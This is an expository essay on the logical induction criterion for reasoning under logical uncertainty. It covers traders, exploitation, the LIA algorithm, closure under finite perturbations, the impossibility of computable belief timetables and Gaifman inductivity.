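# Do the gaps and odd consequences of the logical induction criterion count against it as a definition of good reasoning?

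## What does the logical induction criterion say, and why was it thought to be right?

The logical induction criterion is a formal standard for beliefs about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in *Logical Induction* in September 2016. They constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that any reasoner who meets it has many attractive properties, which they took as evidence that it captures part of what good reasoning is. But the criterion also has gaps, and a few of its consequences look odd or plainly wrong, so it is fair to ask how strong that evidence is.

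### Uncertainty about what follows

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty from logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. In their example, a person knows exactly which program a computer runs but is unsure what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss she didn't see, which makes her uncertainty empirical. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, which she has never worked out, so her uncertainty is logical. Given enough time, she could work out the digit just by thinking, but not how the coin landed.

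Often there isn't time to work out whether a mathematical claim is true. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) opens with the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, which is far beyond any feasible computation. Most people would put the chance that this digit is a 7 at about one in ten, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that answer, but ordinary probability theory rules it out.

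The trouble comes from the law that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. In standard logic everything implies a truth of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. A reasoner must then be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and she must give φ a probability of zero, so in neither case can she give it a probability of 10 percent. The same argument works for any theorem, so anyone who fully obeys the laws of probability is certain of every theorem, however long its shortest proof. The statistician I. J. Good saw the problem by 1950.

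The same problem affects the usual argument for those laws. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner considers fair individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended probability theory by showing that people whose beliefs break its laws are open to Dutch books. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who is unaware of one logical fact that the bookmaker knows. Everyone who doesn't know every theorem is therefore vulnerable, so the test can't be used to tell good mathematicians from bad ones.

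Ian Hacking in 1967, and others since, proposed versions of one repair, which is to enforce the law about implication only once somebody has proved the implication. That leaves open what to believe before then, which was the question. Garrabrant and colleagues instead weakened the test by restricting the bookmaker. Their bookmaker has limited computing power and, to succeed, must win an unlimited amount over endless time while risking only a limited amount.

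### The definition

A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that lists proved sentences day by day. The list for day n, Dₙ, is finite and includes everything on the earlier lists, so D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. In the paper's standing example, Dₙ contains every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

The reasoner keeps a list of probabilities and revises it daily. The definition treats these probabilities as prices in a *market*. A share of φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives φ a probability of 75% on day n must be willing to buy or sell shares of φ at 75 cents that day. Formally, a market is a computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, …, where each Pₙ assigns every sentence a rational number between 0 and 1. The probabilities are dated because what someone believes today can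 differ from what she could work out by tomorrow. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but with fourteen ones they have to stop and count.

A *trader* is a rule that each day buys and sells shares as a continuous function of the prices so far. Its strategy for day n has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁ · (φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ · (φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)),

where ξᵢ is the number of shares of φᵢ that the trader buys (a negative number means a sale) and the subtracted price is the cash that changes hands. The ξ's may depend on every price up to and including today's. A trader needs no view about whether φ is true. One of the paper's examples compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", buys the cheaper and sells the dearer, and so profits from an inconsistency without any information about what φ means.

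The criterion considers only *efficiently computable* traders, whose strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n. The time allowed grows each day, but not exponentially. The limit is polynomial mostly because that is mathematically convenient; a stricter limit on traders would give a weaker standard that takes less computation to meet.

Traders' strategies must be continuous in prices because otherwise a reasoner could lose money at every price it might set. For example, a sentence χ might state that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and worth a dollar, so a trader should buy; if the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and worthless, so a trader should sell. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would therefore make money from the reasoner at any price. A continuous trader that buys at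 one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

It remains to put a value on what a trader holds, and here there's a difficulty, because on most days its holdings include sentences that nobody has settled. The definition handles this by looking at all the possibilities still open. A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic, with what the deductive process has published so far. Propositional logic covers only "and", "or", "not" and the like, so a plausible world may well make a theorem false if its proof has not come out yet. Write PC(Dₙ) for the set of plausible worlds on day n, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the value that a world W gives to everything the trader has bought and sold by then. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

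{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W in PC(Dₙ) }

is bounded below but not bounded above. In words, there is a floor under its losses on every day and in every world plausible at the time, and there is no ceiling on its gains.

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Any sequence of probabilities that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

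### A stubborn price

Suppose a reasoner prices a sentence φ at 60 cents and never changes the price, a trader buys one share of φ every day, and the deductive process publishes φ on day 10.

By the end of day 9 the trader has paid 5.40 dollars for nine shares. In the plausible worlds where φ is false, the shares are worthless and the trader has lost 5.40 dollars. In those where φ is true, the shares are worth 9 dollars, a gain of 3.60. On day 10 the proof of φ arrives, and the worlds where φ is false are no longer plausible. The trader now holds ten shares worth 10 dollars, for which it paid 6. Each further share costs 60 cents and is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the profit grows by 40 cents a day, from 4 dollars on day 10 to 40 on day 100 and 400 on day 1,000. Because the trader is never down by more than 5.40 dollars and its gains have no limit, it exploits the market, and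 so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

Both halves of the definition matter. If φ were a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the same trader would gain 40 cents a day in some plausible worlds and lose 60 cents a day in others, forever. Its losses could grow without limit, so it would not exploit the reasoner. In the original example, if the reasoner had raised the price to a full dollar on day 20, the trader would have made $7.60 by then and nothing afterward. The criterion allows a reasoner to learn slowly and lose money to a trader, as long as the total loss stays under some limit.

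A trader also does not have to wait for a payout. Suppose neither φ nor ψ is provable, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending 5 dollars. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in all of them. A trader that could keep buying at those prices would exploit the market.

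### An algorithm that meets it

A criterion is of little use if nothing can meet it, so "Logical Induction" constructs an algorithm, LIA, and proves that it is a logical inductor. One part of LIA combines all the efficiently computable traders into one. It lists every computer program paired with every polynomial time limit, and by day n it has included the first n traders on the list. Some of these traders could run up unlimited debts, so LIA makes copies of each with budgets of one dollar, two dollars, three and so on, and shrinks any trade that could break a copy's budget in a plausible world. The copy of trader k with budget b enters the mixture with weight 2^(−k−b). The other part of LIA searches each day for prices at which the mixture's strategy has almost nothing to gain. Because the strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the mixture buys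 only sentences that cost a full dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, and such trades can't make a profit. LIA finds a close enough approximation by brute force, so that the mixture gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world, and at most one dollar over all days. If some trader exploited these prices, one of its budgeted copies would exploit them too, and so would the mixture, which contains a fixed fraction of that copy and can lose at most two dollars on everything else. But the mixture never gains more than a dollar, so no efficiently computable trader can exploit LIA's prices.

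### Why the authors thought they had found something

The informal argument for the criterion is that a logical inductor has to learn any mathematical pattern that an efficient method can detect. If its prices never came to reflect the pattern, some trader could use it to make money forever, which the criterion rules out.

The proofs show that if the prices lacked a certain good property, a trader could exploit them. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs. For each particular n, there is a proof that the output is one of the three, because one can run the program, though that may take a very long time. A trader could buy a share of the nth such statement whenever its price on day n is below, say, 95 cents, wait for the proof, collect at least five cents, and start again. If the price were that low infinitely often, the trader's gains would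 have no limit. A logical inductor rules this out, so its price can be below 95 cents only finitely often, and the same holds for any other threshold below a dollar. The probability of the nth statement on day n therefore tends to 1, even if the deductive process will need a million more days, or far longer, to confirm it. "Logical Induction" compares this to G. H. Hardy, who had reason to trust the next of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

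Similar arguments about traders establish other properties. The probability of each sentence settles on a single value, because if its price swung back and forth forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. These final values, called *limit beliefs*, obey all the laws of probability. For digits of pi too remote for any efficient method to predict, the probability of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10%, the answer that ordinary probability theory ruled out. A sentence like χ, built to be true only when its own probability is below some number p, ends up with a probability very close to p.

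"Logical Induction" acknowledges that nobody knows what a full solution to logical uncertainty would look like. To judge whether such results amount to good reasoning, it compares them with 17 desiderata, which are properties a good reasoner is thought to need, identified before any definition is chosen. Many of these are decades old and come from quite separate literatures. The last column gives the paper's own verdicts.

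| | Desideratum | What it asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can produce and refine the probabilities | Met |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | With endless time to think, beliefs become logically consistent | Met |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Related sentences get fitting probabilities before anyone settles them | Met |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Lacking better information, go by how often similar claims are true | Met |
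| 5 | Calibration | About 80% of the claims believed at 80% are true | Met |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No extreme beliefs without a proof | Met |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory with listable axioms has some probability above zero | Met |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | With enough time, match an ideal predictor of sequences, up to a constant factor | Met |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities exist and roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Met |
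| 10 | Introspection | Someone who knows a thing knows that she knows it | Met |
| 11 | Self-trust | Expect one's later beliefs to be more accurate than today's | Met |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book in practice | Met |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Seeing every instance of a general claim leads to certainty about it | Impossible alongside 1 and 2 |
| 14 | Efficiency | The method runs fast enough to use | Not met |
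| 15 | Decision rationality | Thinking goes to the claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory gets credit for explaining facts already known | Unclear |

The twelve successes look more impressive given that the authors designed for only two of them, the first and the twelfth. They wanted something computable that an efficient bookmaker could not exploit. Numbers 2 to 11, including calibration and self-trust, followed as theorems, without clauses added to secure them. From this the authors argued that the criterion captures "a portion" of what it means to manage logical uncertainty. They cited Bayesian probability theory as a precedent, because part of the support for it is that many good properties follow from the single demand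 that a reasoner not be open to a Dutch book.

The argument was central to how they presented the work. In *Logical Induction*, the slides for a talk given before the paper came out, Critch listed four desirable properties, among them a coherent limit and non-dogmatism, and said that a single criterion "implies them all". The following year, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) made the same case more briefly. The force of this argument from fruitfulness depends partly on which properties are listed, because a property can be good evidence for the criterion only if a good reasoner should have it. The authors had doubts about at least one of their own entries. They remarked that unlimited introspection may not be desirable, since people seem entitled to some knowledge that they don't know they have, and it is hard to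 say where knowing that one knows should stop.

### What they conceded

The authors acknowledged the weak points from the start. MIRI's 2016 public announcement, *New paper*, described the algorithm as computable "though inefficient", and in the paper itself they went further, calling the result theoretically interesting but impractical. LIA uses its resources badly and has no way to prioritize questions, so nobody can ask it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example. Nearly all the good properties hold either in the limit or as *asymptotic guarantees*, which means that errors eventually shrink to zero, but with no bound on how long they take to become small. The authors granted that a reader might for this reason dispute some of the entries marked "met".

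"Logical Induction" gives a mixed assessment of how well the criterion handles old evidence. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit doesn't quite fit Newton's equations, and when Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy, this old fact counted strongly in its favor. A perfect Bayesian could never gain confidence in a theory this way, because she would already have used the fact in judging every possible theory. A logical inductor does get better over time at finding patterns in data it already has, so something like the boost to Einstein's theory can happen. But it gets its "theories" by going through a list of all efficient methods, which falls far short of explaining how anyone thinks of a new one.

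Some of these concessions concern LIA and others concern the criterion. The difference matters for judging the definition, because a slow algorithm doesn't show that the standard it meets is a bad one. "Logical Induction" makes this point with a comparison to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a 1960s model of ideal prediction that is uncomputable but has still been useful as a picture of what practical methods approximate. If someone found a much faster logical inductor tomorrow, the complaint about wasted resources would lose much of its force, and the definition would not have changed. The reliance on asymptotic guarantees, by contrast, comes from the word "unbounded" in the definition of exploitation, so every logical inductor inherits it.

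### Three ways for a definition to go wrong

Complaints about the criterion itself come in three kinds, and they do different amounts of damage.

The criterion may *permit too much*, if some sequence of probabilities counts as a logical inductor even though it contains beliefs that no sensible person would call reasonable. It may *forbid too much*, if beliefs that look perfectly good turn out to be open to exploitation. Or it may *leave out too much*, since the ban on exploitation doesn't settle some things one would like an account of good reasoning to settle, such as which question to work on next, or what would have followed from a choice one didn't make.

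Anyone who holds that good reasoning is whatever meets the criterion has to answer three kinds of example: those where the criterion permits something unreasonable, those where it is silent, and those where it forbids something reasonable. "Logical Induction" claims only that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning. If that is right, a reasoner can satisfy it and still be foolish in other ways, so the first two kinds of example show only that further conditions are needed. The third kind is a more serious problem, because it would mean that a reasoner could reason well without meeting the criterion, and adding conditions cannot make a standard less strict.

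The line between permitting too much and being silent is a little blurred, since a standard that doesn't address a question permits every answer to it. As a rough rule, the criterion permits too much when it allows bad prices, and it is silent when the prices are fine but leave the question unanswered.

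## Can a logical inductor believe anything at all on a given day?

A logical inductor can believe anything at all on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this in a theorem they call Closure under Finite Perturbations. If the prices of two markets agree on all but finitely many days, then either both markets are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor's beliefs are ruined on day 23 by setting every price to zero, and the resulting market is still a logical inductor.

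### Why a ruined day makes no difference

Exploitation requires unlimited gains, and no trader can make those in one day. Suppose a trader never buys or sells more than 1,000 shares on day 23. A share's price and its value are both between $0 and $1, so that day's trading can add or subtract at most $1,000. If the trader's gains over all the other days are bounded, they stay bounded when day 23 is included, and the same is true of its losses. The argument works for any finite number of ruined days.

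The proof has to account for traders that use prices from much earlier days. A trader might look up what φ cost on day 1 and buy that many shares every day from then on, so changing the day 1 price would change its trades forever. If a trader T exploits the original market, Garrabrant and colleagues build a copy, T′, with the original price written into its program wherever T would look up a price from an altered day. Once the altered days are over, T′ makes exactly the trades in the new market that T makes in the old one. Their totals differ only by a fixed sum from the earlier trades, so T′ exploits the new market. The same argument works in the other direction.

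Storing the old prices doesn't slow T′ down in any way that counts, because a fixed list has no effect on whether a program runs in polynomial time. The list does have to be finite. For LIA it is, since LIA gives a price above zero to only finitely many sentences each day. (A reasoner whose first-day prices formed an endless table of hard answers would be another matter. Wiping the table would take away information that traders could read off the prices but couldn't compute.)

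### A dollar for "0 = 1"

Suppose someone runs LIA but overwrites one price, so that a share of "0 = 1" costs a full dollar on each of the first 10¹⁰⁰ days (the universe is about 5 × 10¹² days old). The deductive process may well output a refutation of "0 = 1" in the first week, but the price stays at a dollar. A trader that sells one of these worthless shares each day makes 10¹⁰⁰ dollars. Then LIA's own price returns, and the trader stops making money. Because its total profit is finite, the trader has not exploited the market, and the market is still a logical inductor.

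The same method works for any sentence and any price, so for any finite list of prices, however absurd, some logical inductor has exactly those prices on day 23. Even with a complete record of somebody's beliefs over a million days, nobody could tell whether she meets the criterion. She would meet it if she used LIA's prices from day 1,000,001 onward, and fail it if she instead priced some proved sentence at 60 cents forever.

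Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the theorem in connection with Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the advice never to give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The natural extension to mathematics is to avoid extreme probabilities for anything not yet proved or refuted. They say that logical inductors break this extended rule, so their verdict on the sixth desideratum, no extreme beliefs without a proof, is a little generous. The version they prove is about limit beliefs: the probability of a sentence can tend to 1 only if the sentence is provable, and to 0 only if it is refutable.

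The trader behind that result starts with a dollar. It buys one share of φ once the price is below 50 cents, another once it is below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. If the price sank to zero for good, the trader would keep acquiring shares without ever spending more than its dollar. Unless the axioms refute φ, some plausible world always makes φ true, and the value of the shares in such a world would grow without limit. So the criterion forbids permanent certainty without proof but allows temporary certainty of any length. In the paper's example, a logical inductor may be sure for a while that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but it can't remain sure forever.

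This makes the theorem somewhat less damaging. Cromwell's rule matters a great deal to a Bayesian because no evidence can raise a probability of zero under Bayes' theorem. A logical inductor that gives a sentence probability zero on day 23 can still give it a positive probability on day 24.

### Laws for a moment and laws for a sequence

Ordinary probability theory constrains the beliefs a reasoner holds at any one moment. Suppose she prices φ at 70 cents and "not φ" at 60. A bookmaker can sell her one share of each for $1.30, pay out a dollar on whichever is true, and keep 30 cents. That single guaranteed loss counts against her beliefs at that moment. The laws of probability don't constrain how today's beliefs relate to tomorrow's unless one adds a rule for learning from evidence. The logical induction criterion constrains the whole sequence of beliefs but not the beliefs on any particular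 day, so a loss of 30 cents, or even 30 million dollars, doesn't violate it.

Garrabrant and colleagues had to allow for unreasonable prices in some of their own definitions. The conditional probability of φ given ψ is usually the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ. But a logical inductor may not yet have learned how "and" works for these two sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a day 17 on which "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, which would make the conditional probability 1,200 percent, so they cap it at 100 percent. They also use the theorem about ruined days to prove that a logical inductor conditioned on a consistent new axiom is still a logical inductor. The proof divides by the price of the axiom, which may be close to zero on some early days. There are only finitely many such days, so they change the prices on those days, prove the result for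 the changed market, and use the theorem to extend it to the original market.

Expected values needed similar care. To estimate a quantity X known to lie between 0 and 1, the paper averages the probabilities that X exceeds evenly spaced values, such as 0, 0.1, and so on up to 0.9. This average always lies between 0 and 1, however confused the reasoner is. The more obvious method is to cut the range into ten intervals, multiply the lower end of each by the probability that X falls in it, and add up the results. But a reasoner who hasn't noticed that X can be in only one interval might give all ten a probability of 1, and the estimate would then be 0 + 0.1 + … + 0.9 = 4.5.

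People who want advice from the theory tend to expect more than this. The online forum question *How much is known about the “inference rules” of logical induction?* starts from the way people reason about the Collatz conjecture, a claim about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Someone who learns that a computer has checked the conjecture up to some large number becomes more confident that it is true in general. The asker took logical induction to supply, in principle, the rules that such updates should follow, and proposed two, one of which was that seeing a single case confirmed should never make the general claim less likely.

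A logical inductor can break that rule on any given day. Suppose the proof of some case appears on day 500. If we take any logical inductor and change its price for the general claim to zero on that day, the result is still a logical inductor.

A weaker result does hold. Let H be a general claim and E one of its cases. The probability of H given E is at least the probability of "H and E", because it equals that probability divided by the probability of E, which is at most 1. Since H implies E, "H and E" is true exactly when H is. Along any sequence of such pairs that an efficient program can list, a logical inductor learns to give H and "H and E" nearly equal probabilities. So conditioning on a confirmed case can lower the probability of the general claim only by an amount that shrinks to zero, though there is no guaranteed date by which it is small.

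The asker's other rule concerned what happens as confirmed cases accumulate without end. If the asker wants belief in the general claim to approach certainty, the rule is Gaifman inductivity, which no computable reasoner with coherent limit beliefs can satisfy.

The criterion doesn't contain inference rules in the asker's sense. Yesterday's prices in a logical inductor place no limit on today's, whereas a Bayesian's new belief follows from her old one and the evidence.

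### Whose traders, in what order, and how rich

Two people who each run LIA and overwrite nothing can still get different prices every day. LIA can use any computable list of the efficient traders, and its search stops at the first acceptable prices, so the outcome also depends on the order in which it tries them. The weights 2^(−k−b) are a convenient choice too. In effect they set each trader's starting wealth, and they play roughly the role of a Bayesian's prior probabilities. Nothing in the criterion favors one choice over another, and this freedom causes a separate problem when a rich trader's bets can steer an agent's decisions.

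Given endless time, any two logical inductors over the same axioms become certain of the same theorems, but they can still settle on different probabilities for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. For any finite set of such sentences and any coherent probabilities for them, some logical inductor has limit beliefs as close to those probabilities as one likes. The main general constraint is that the probabilities of simple sentences of this kind can't end up too close to 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit belief in a sentence that the axioms don't refute is at least C · 2^(−κ), where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sentence. The constant C is positive, but it differs from one logical inductor to another and may be tiny.

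"Logical Induction" acknowledges that the definition of a trader is also open to revision. One could allow only traders that run in linear time, or only those whose purchases vary with prices in a piecewise-linear way. One could also hide the prices and show traders only random verdicts of "true" or "false", with probabilities set by the market's prices. Each change gives a somewhat different standard based on the same method of induction.

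The polynomial time limit matters less than one might think, though it looks like the most arbitrary choice. We can turn any logical inductor into a market that meets a much stricter criterion by keeping only its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2ⁿ), and renumbering those days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Even traders allowed exponential time can't exploit this market, relative to a deductive process thinned to the same days.

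To see why, suppose that an exponential-time trader exploits the thinned market. Its strategy for the nth kept day takes at most about 2^(n^c) steps, for some constant c. That day is number 2^(2ⁿ) in the original market, so a polynomial-time trader may use at least that many steps on it, which is far more than 2^(n^c) for large n. A polynomial-time trader could therefore make no trades on the other days, copy the exponential-time trader on the kept ones, and exploit the original market, which is impossible if the original is a logical inductor.

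So the choice between polynomial and exponential time is partly a choice about how to number the days. Depending on the numbering, the same reasoner can meet a weak standard over many days or a strong one over few. This answers the complaint about the cut-off, but it makes it even less clear what a guarantee about "day n" means in hours and minutes. It also shows again how little the criterion constrains individual days. Someone who starts from the thinned market can fill the gaps with any prices she likes, so her prices may never settle, even though the kept days meet the stricter standard.

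### What LIA guarantees beyond the criterion

The criterion puts no figure on how much a trader may gain, but for LIA one can work out a figure from the proof that it meets the criterion. Let G be the total gain of trader k's copy with budget b by some day, in any world still plausible then. Since the mixture gains less than a dollar and everything else in it loses at most two,

2^(−k−b) · G − 2 ≤ the mixture's gain < 1,

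and therefore

G < 3 · 2^(k+b).

For the twentieth trader on the list with a budget of one dollar, the limit is 3 · 2²¹, or $6,291,456. If that trader makes 10 cents a day from some mistake in the prices, the mistake can last for almost 63 million days, or about 172,000 years. Moving the same trader to the top of the list cuts the limit to $12 and the duration to at most 120 days, but the criterion is satisfied with either list.

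These figures are upper bounds, and for some mistakes a trader that bets more gives a much tighter bound. Suppose that φ and "not φ" together cost 90 cents. Exactly one of them is true in every plausible world, so buying both guarantees a profit of 10 cents, and a trader can safely buy as many pairs as it likes. Let the twentieth trader buy 2ⁿ pairs on day n whenever the gap is 10 cents or more, tapering off smoothly for smaller gaps. On day 26 it would make about $6.7 million, which is over the limit on its profits. LIA therefore can't leave a gap that wide on day 26 or later for any sentence this trader watches.

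Bets on unproved theorems are different, because the trader has to carry the risk until the proof arrives, and its budget limits how much it can stake in the meantime. The bound then limits the money lost but not how long the price of a given theorem takes to come close to a dollar, which is in general uncomputable.

Twentieth place is also far too optimistic. If the list goes through programs in order of length, a program of 1,000 bits, which is quite short, has about 10³⁰¹ others ahead of it. LIA doesn't let trader k trade before day k, so this one couldn't start until about day 10³⁰¹, and the limit on its gains would be around 2 to the power 10³⁰¹.

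Even so, the bound separates LIA from its vandalized versions. A market that prices "0 = 1" at a dollar for 10¹⁰⁰ days loses far more than LIA could lose to any of the first 300 traders on its list. A stricter criterion could require that trader k with budget b never gain more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. This would rule out a good deal of nonsense, but it would also make the definition of good reasoning depend on which list of traders one chose. The original criterion avoids that choice, but it places no constraint on any particular day.

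### Judging the whole process

A defender of the criterion can reply that this objection applies it to the wrong thing. The criterion is a standard for a process of changing one's mind, so it can't be used to judge a single day's prices. Similarly, a sequence can begin with a million sevens and still tend to zero, and nobody thinks this makes the definition of a limit faulty. A reasoner with limited time also has to be wrong about some things on any given day. Full coherence every day would require certainty about every theorem, and the theory was designed to avoid that requirement.

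The comparison with limits is fair, and it answers anyone who thought the theorem showed a mistake in the definition. The point about limited time is weaker, because a definition could impose daily requirements that fall short of full coherence. It could require, for instance, that a sentence cost a dollar once the deductive process has published it, or that φ and "not φ" add up to a dollar whenever both are on the reasoner's list. She could check either condition in finite time on any day, without knowing a theorem that nobody has proved yet. A logical inductor can violate both for 10¹⁰⁰ days, and limited computing power doesn't excuse a reasoner who pays a dollar for "0 = 1" when she has its refutation in front of her.

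Accepting the reply also means that a mathematician can't use the criterion to judge whether it is reasonable to be 98 percent sure of an unproved conjecture this morning, because the criterion is compatible with any level of confidence on a given day. Many people wanted a theory of good reasoning to answer such questions. She could ask what probability LIA would assign, but she would have to choose a list of traders, and the answer can depend on that choice. Or she could argue that a method's long-run guarantee is a reason to trust it now, but philosophers disagreed about that well before logical induction.

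## Which missing guarantees could no computable reasoner give?

Some of the guarantees that critics miss in the logical induction criterion are impossible for any computable reasoner to give, so their absence is no reason to prefer another definition for such reasoners. Lopez-Wild (2024) made a similar argument about ordinary probability in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person's probabilities must add up correctly over infinite lists of exclusive possibilities or only over finite ones. Lopez-Wild proved that, on a broad class of spaces, no program can compute probabilities that add up only over finite lists, and concluded that the stricter rule is the right one for bounded agents.

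Two complaints about logical inductors invite the reply that no computable reasoner could give the missing guarantee. One is that nobody can say how long an inductor will take to believe a given theorem. The other is that an inductor can remain uncertain of a general law even when every instance of it is confirmed.

### No timetable for theorems

A logical inductor's price for each theorem tends to a dollar. Suppose someone wants a timetable for this, meaning a function f that takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and returns a day, such that

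if φ is provable, then Pₙ(φ) > 1 − ε for every n > f(φ, ε).

If φ isn't provable, f still returns a day, but nothing has to happen by that day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can compute such a function for any logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs, as the axioms of Peano arithmetic are.

Their proof starts by supposing that a program does compute f. Take any sentence φ and run two searches side by side. The first goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of φ. The second goes through all pairs of whole numbers b and n, looking for a pair with

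n > f(φ, 1/b) and Pₙ(φ) ≤ 1 − 1/b.

Such a pair is a day on which φ costs less than the timetable allows for a theorem.

If φ is provable, the first search finds a proof, and the second finds nothing, because the timetable is right about theorems. If φ is not provable, the first search finds nothing. But a logical inductor's limit belief in an unprovable sentence is always below 1. Say it is 0.97. The price then eventually stays below 98 cents, so the second search succeeds once it tries b = 50 with a late enough day. One search always succeeds, and whichever it is reveals whether φ is a theorem. The two searches together would therefore decide, for every sentence, whether the axioms prove it, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this. (If φ says that a certain program halts, the searches would solve Alan Turing's halting problem.)

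No program can compute an upper bound on f either, because such a bound would itself serve as a timetable. For any computable timetable, even one as generous as 10 to the power 10 to the power of the length of φ, some theorem will take longer.

### Which assumptions do the work

The proof uses the facts that a program can compute a logical inductor's prices and that a logical inductor never becomes permanently certain of anything without a proof. The result needs both. If prices didn't have to be computable, a reasoner that could see which sentences are theorems could price them all at a dollar on day 1. If a reasoner could be permanently certain without proof, it could believe every theorem on time by pricing every sentence, true or false, at a dollar from the start.

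That reasoner is absurd, but it suggests a compromise. Perhaps a reasoner could become certain of a few sentences it can't prove, keep its limit beliefs coherent, and get a timetable in return. A variation on the proof shows that this can't work. Suppose the reasoner's prices are computable, its limit beliefs in φ and "not φ" always add up to 1, and a computable function g gives a day after which any theorem φ costs more than 75 cents. Given any sentence φ, wait for one of two events:

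- φ costs 75 cents or less on some day after g(φ), which shows that φ is not provable;
- "not φ" costs 75 cents or less on some day after g(not φ), which shows that φ is not refutable.

One of these must happen, because two limit beliefs that add up to 1 can't both be above a half. So a program could sort all sentences into two groups, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other. A strengthened form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a program.

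The variation doesn't need the ban on certainty without proof, and it rules out a timetable even for a fixed margin of 25 cents. It applies to any rival to logical induction that has computable prices and coherent limit beliefs. Someone who rejects the criterion because it sets no date by which each theorem will be believed therefore has the same reason to reject every such rival.

### Certainty from examples

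In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition on how a reasoner should learn from examples. Logicians call a claim of the form "for every x, ψ(x)" a Π₁ sentence if a computer can check each instance. One example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *Gaifman inductivity* requires that the reasoner's belief in such a sentence approach certainty as the set of confirmed instances grows to include all of them.

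A logical inductor fails Gaifman inductivity on the claim C that Peano arithmetic is consistent, written as "for every n, the nth proof does not end in 0 = 1". If C is true, the axioms prove each instance by inspecting the nth proof, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they don't prove C itself. A logical inductor's limit belief in C is therefore below 1, even though every instance is confirmed. So Gaifman inductivity, the thirteenth desideratum on the list, is in some tension with the sixth, which bans extreme beliefs without a proof.

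Dropping the sixth would not help a computable reasoner, and a recent theorem makes the reason fairly easy to see. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, started from two constraints that the philosopher Hilary Putnam placed on any logic of induction: its language should be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible in some sense. They used a stronger version of Gaifman's idea, which also covers claims whose instances no computer can check:

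P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

Suppose that P gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, and that it gives "A or B" the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever the axioms prove that A and B can't both be true. Mercier and colleagues proved that if P also meets Gaifman's condition, it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

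The proof starts with simple sentences and adds one "for every" or "there exists" at a time, which covers all of arithmetic. The axioms settle every checkable instance correctly, so P assigns probability 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones. Now take a claim "for every x, ψ(x)" and suppose that P assigns the correct probability, 1 or 0, to each instance. If the claim is true, every finite batch of instances has probability 1, so the limit, which is the claim's probability, is also 1. If the claim is false, some instance has probability 0, so every batch containing it has probability 0, and so does the claim. Claims that something exists are negations of "for every" claims, so P assigns them the correct probabilities too.

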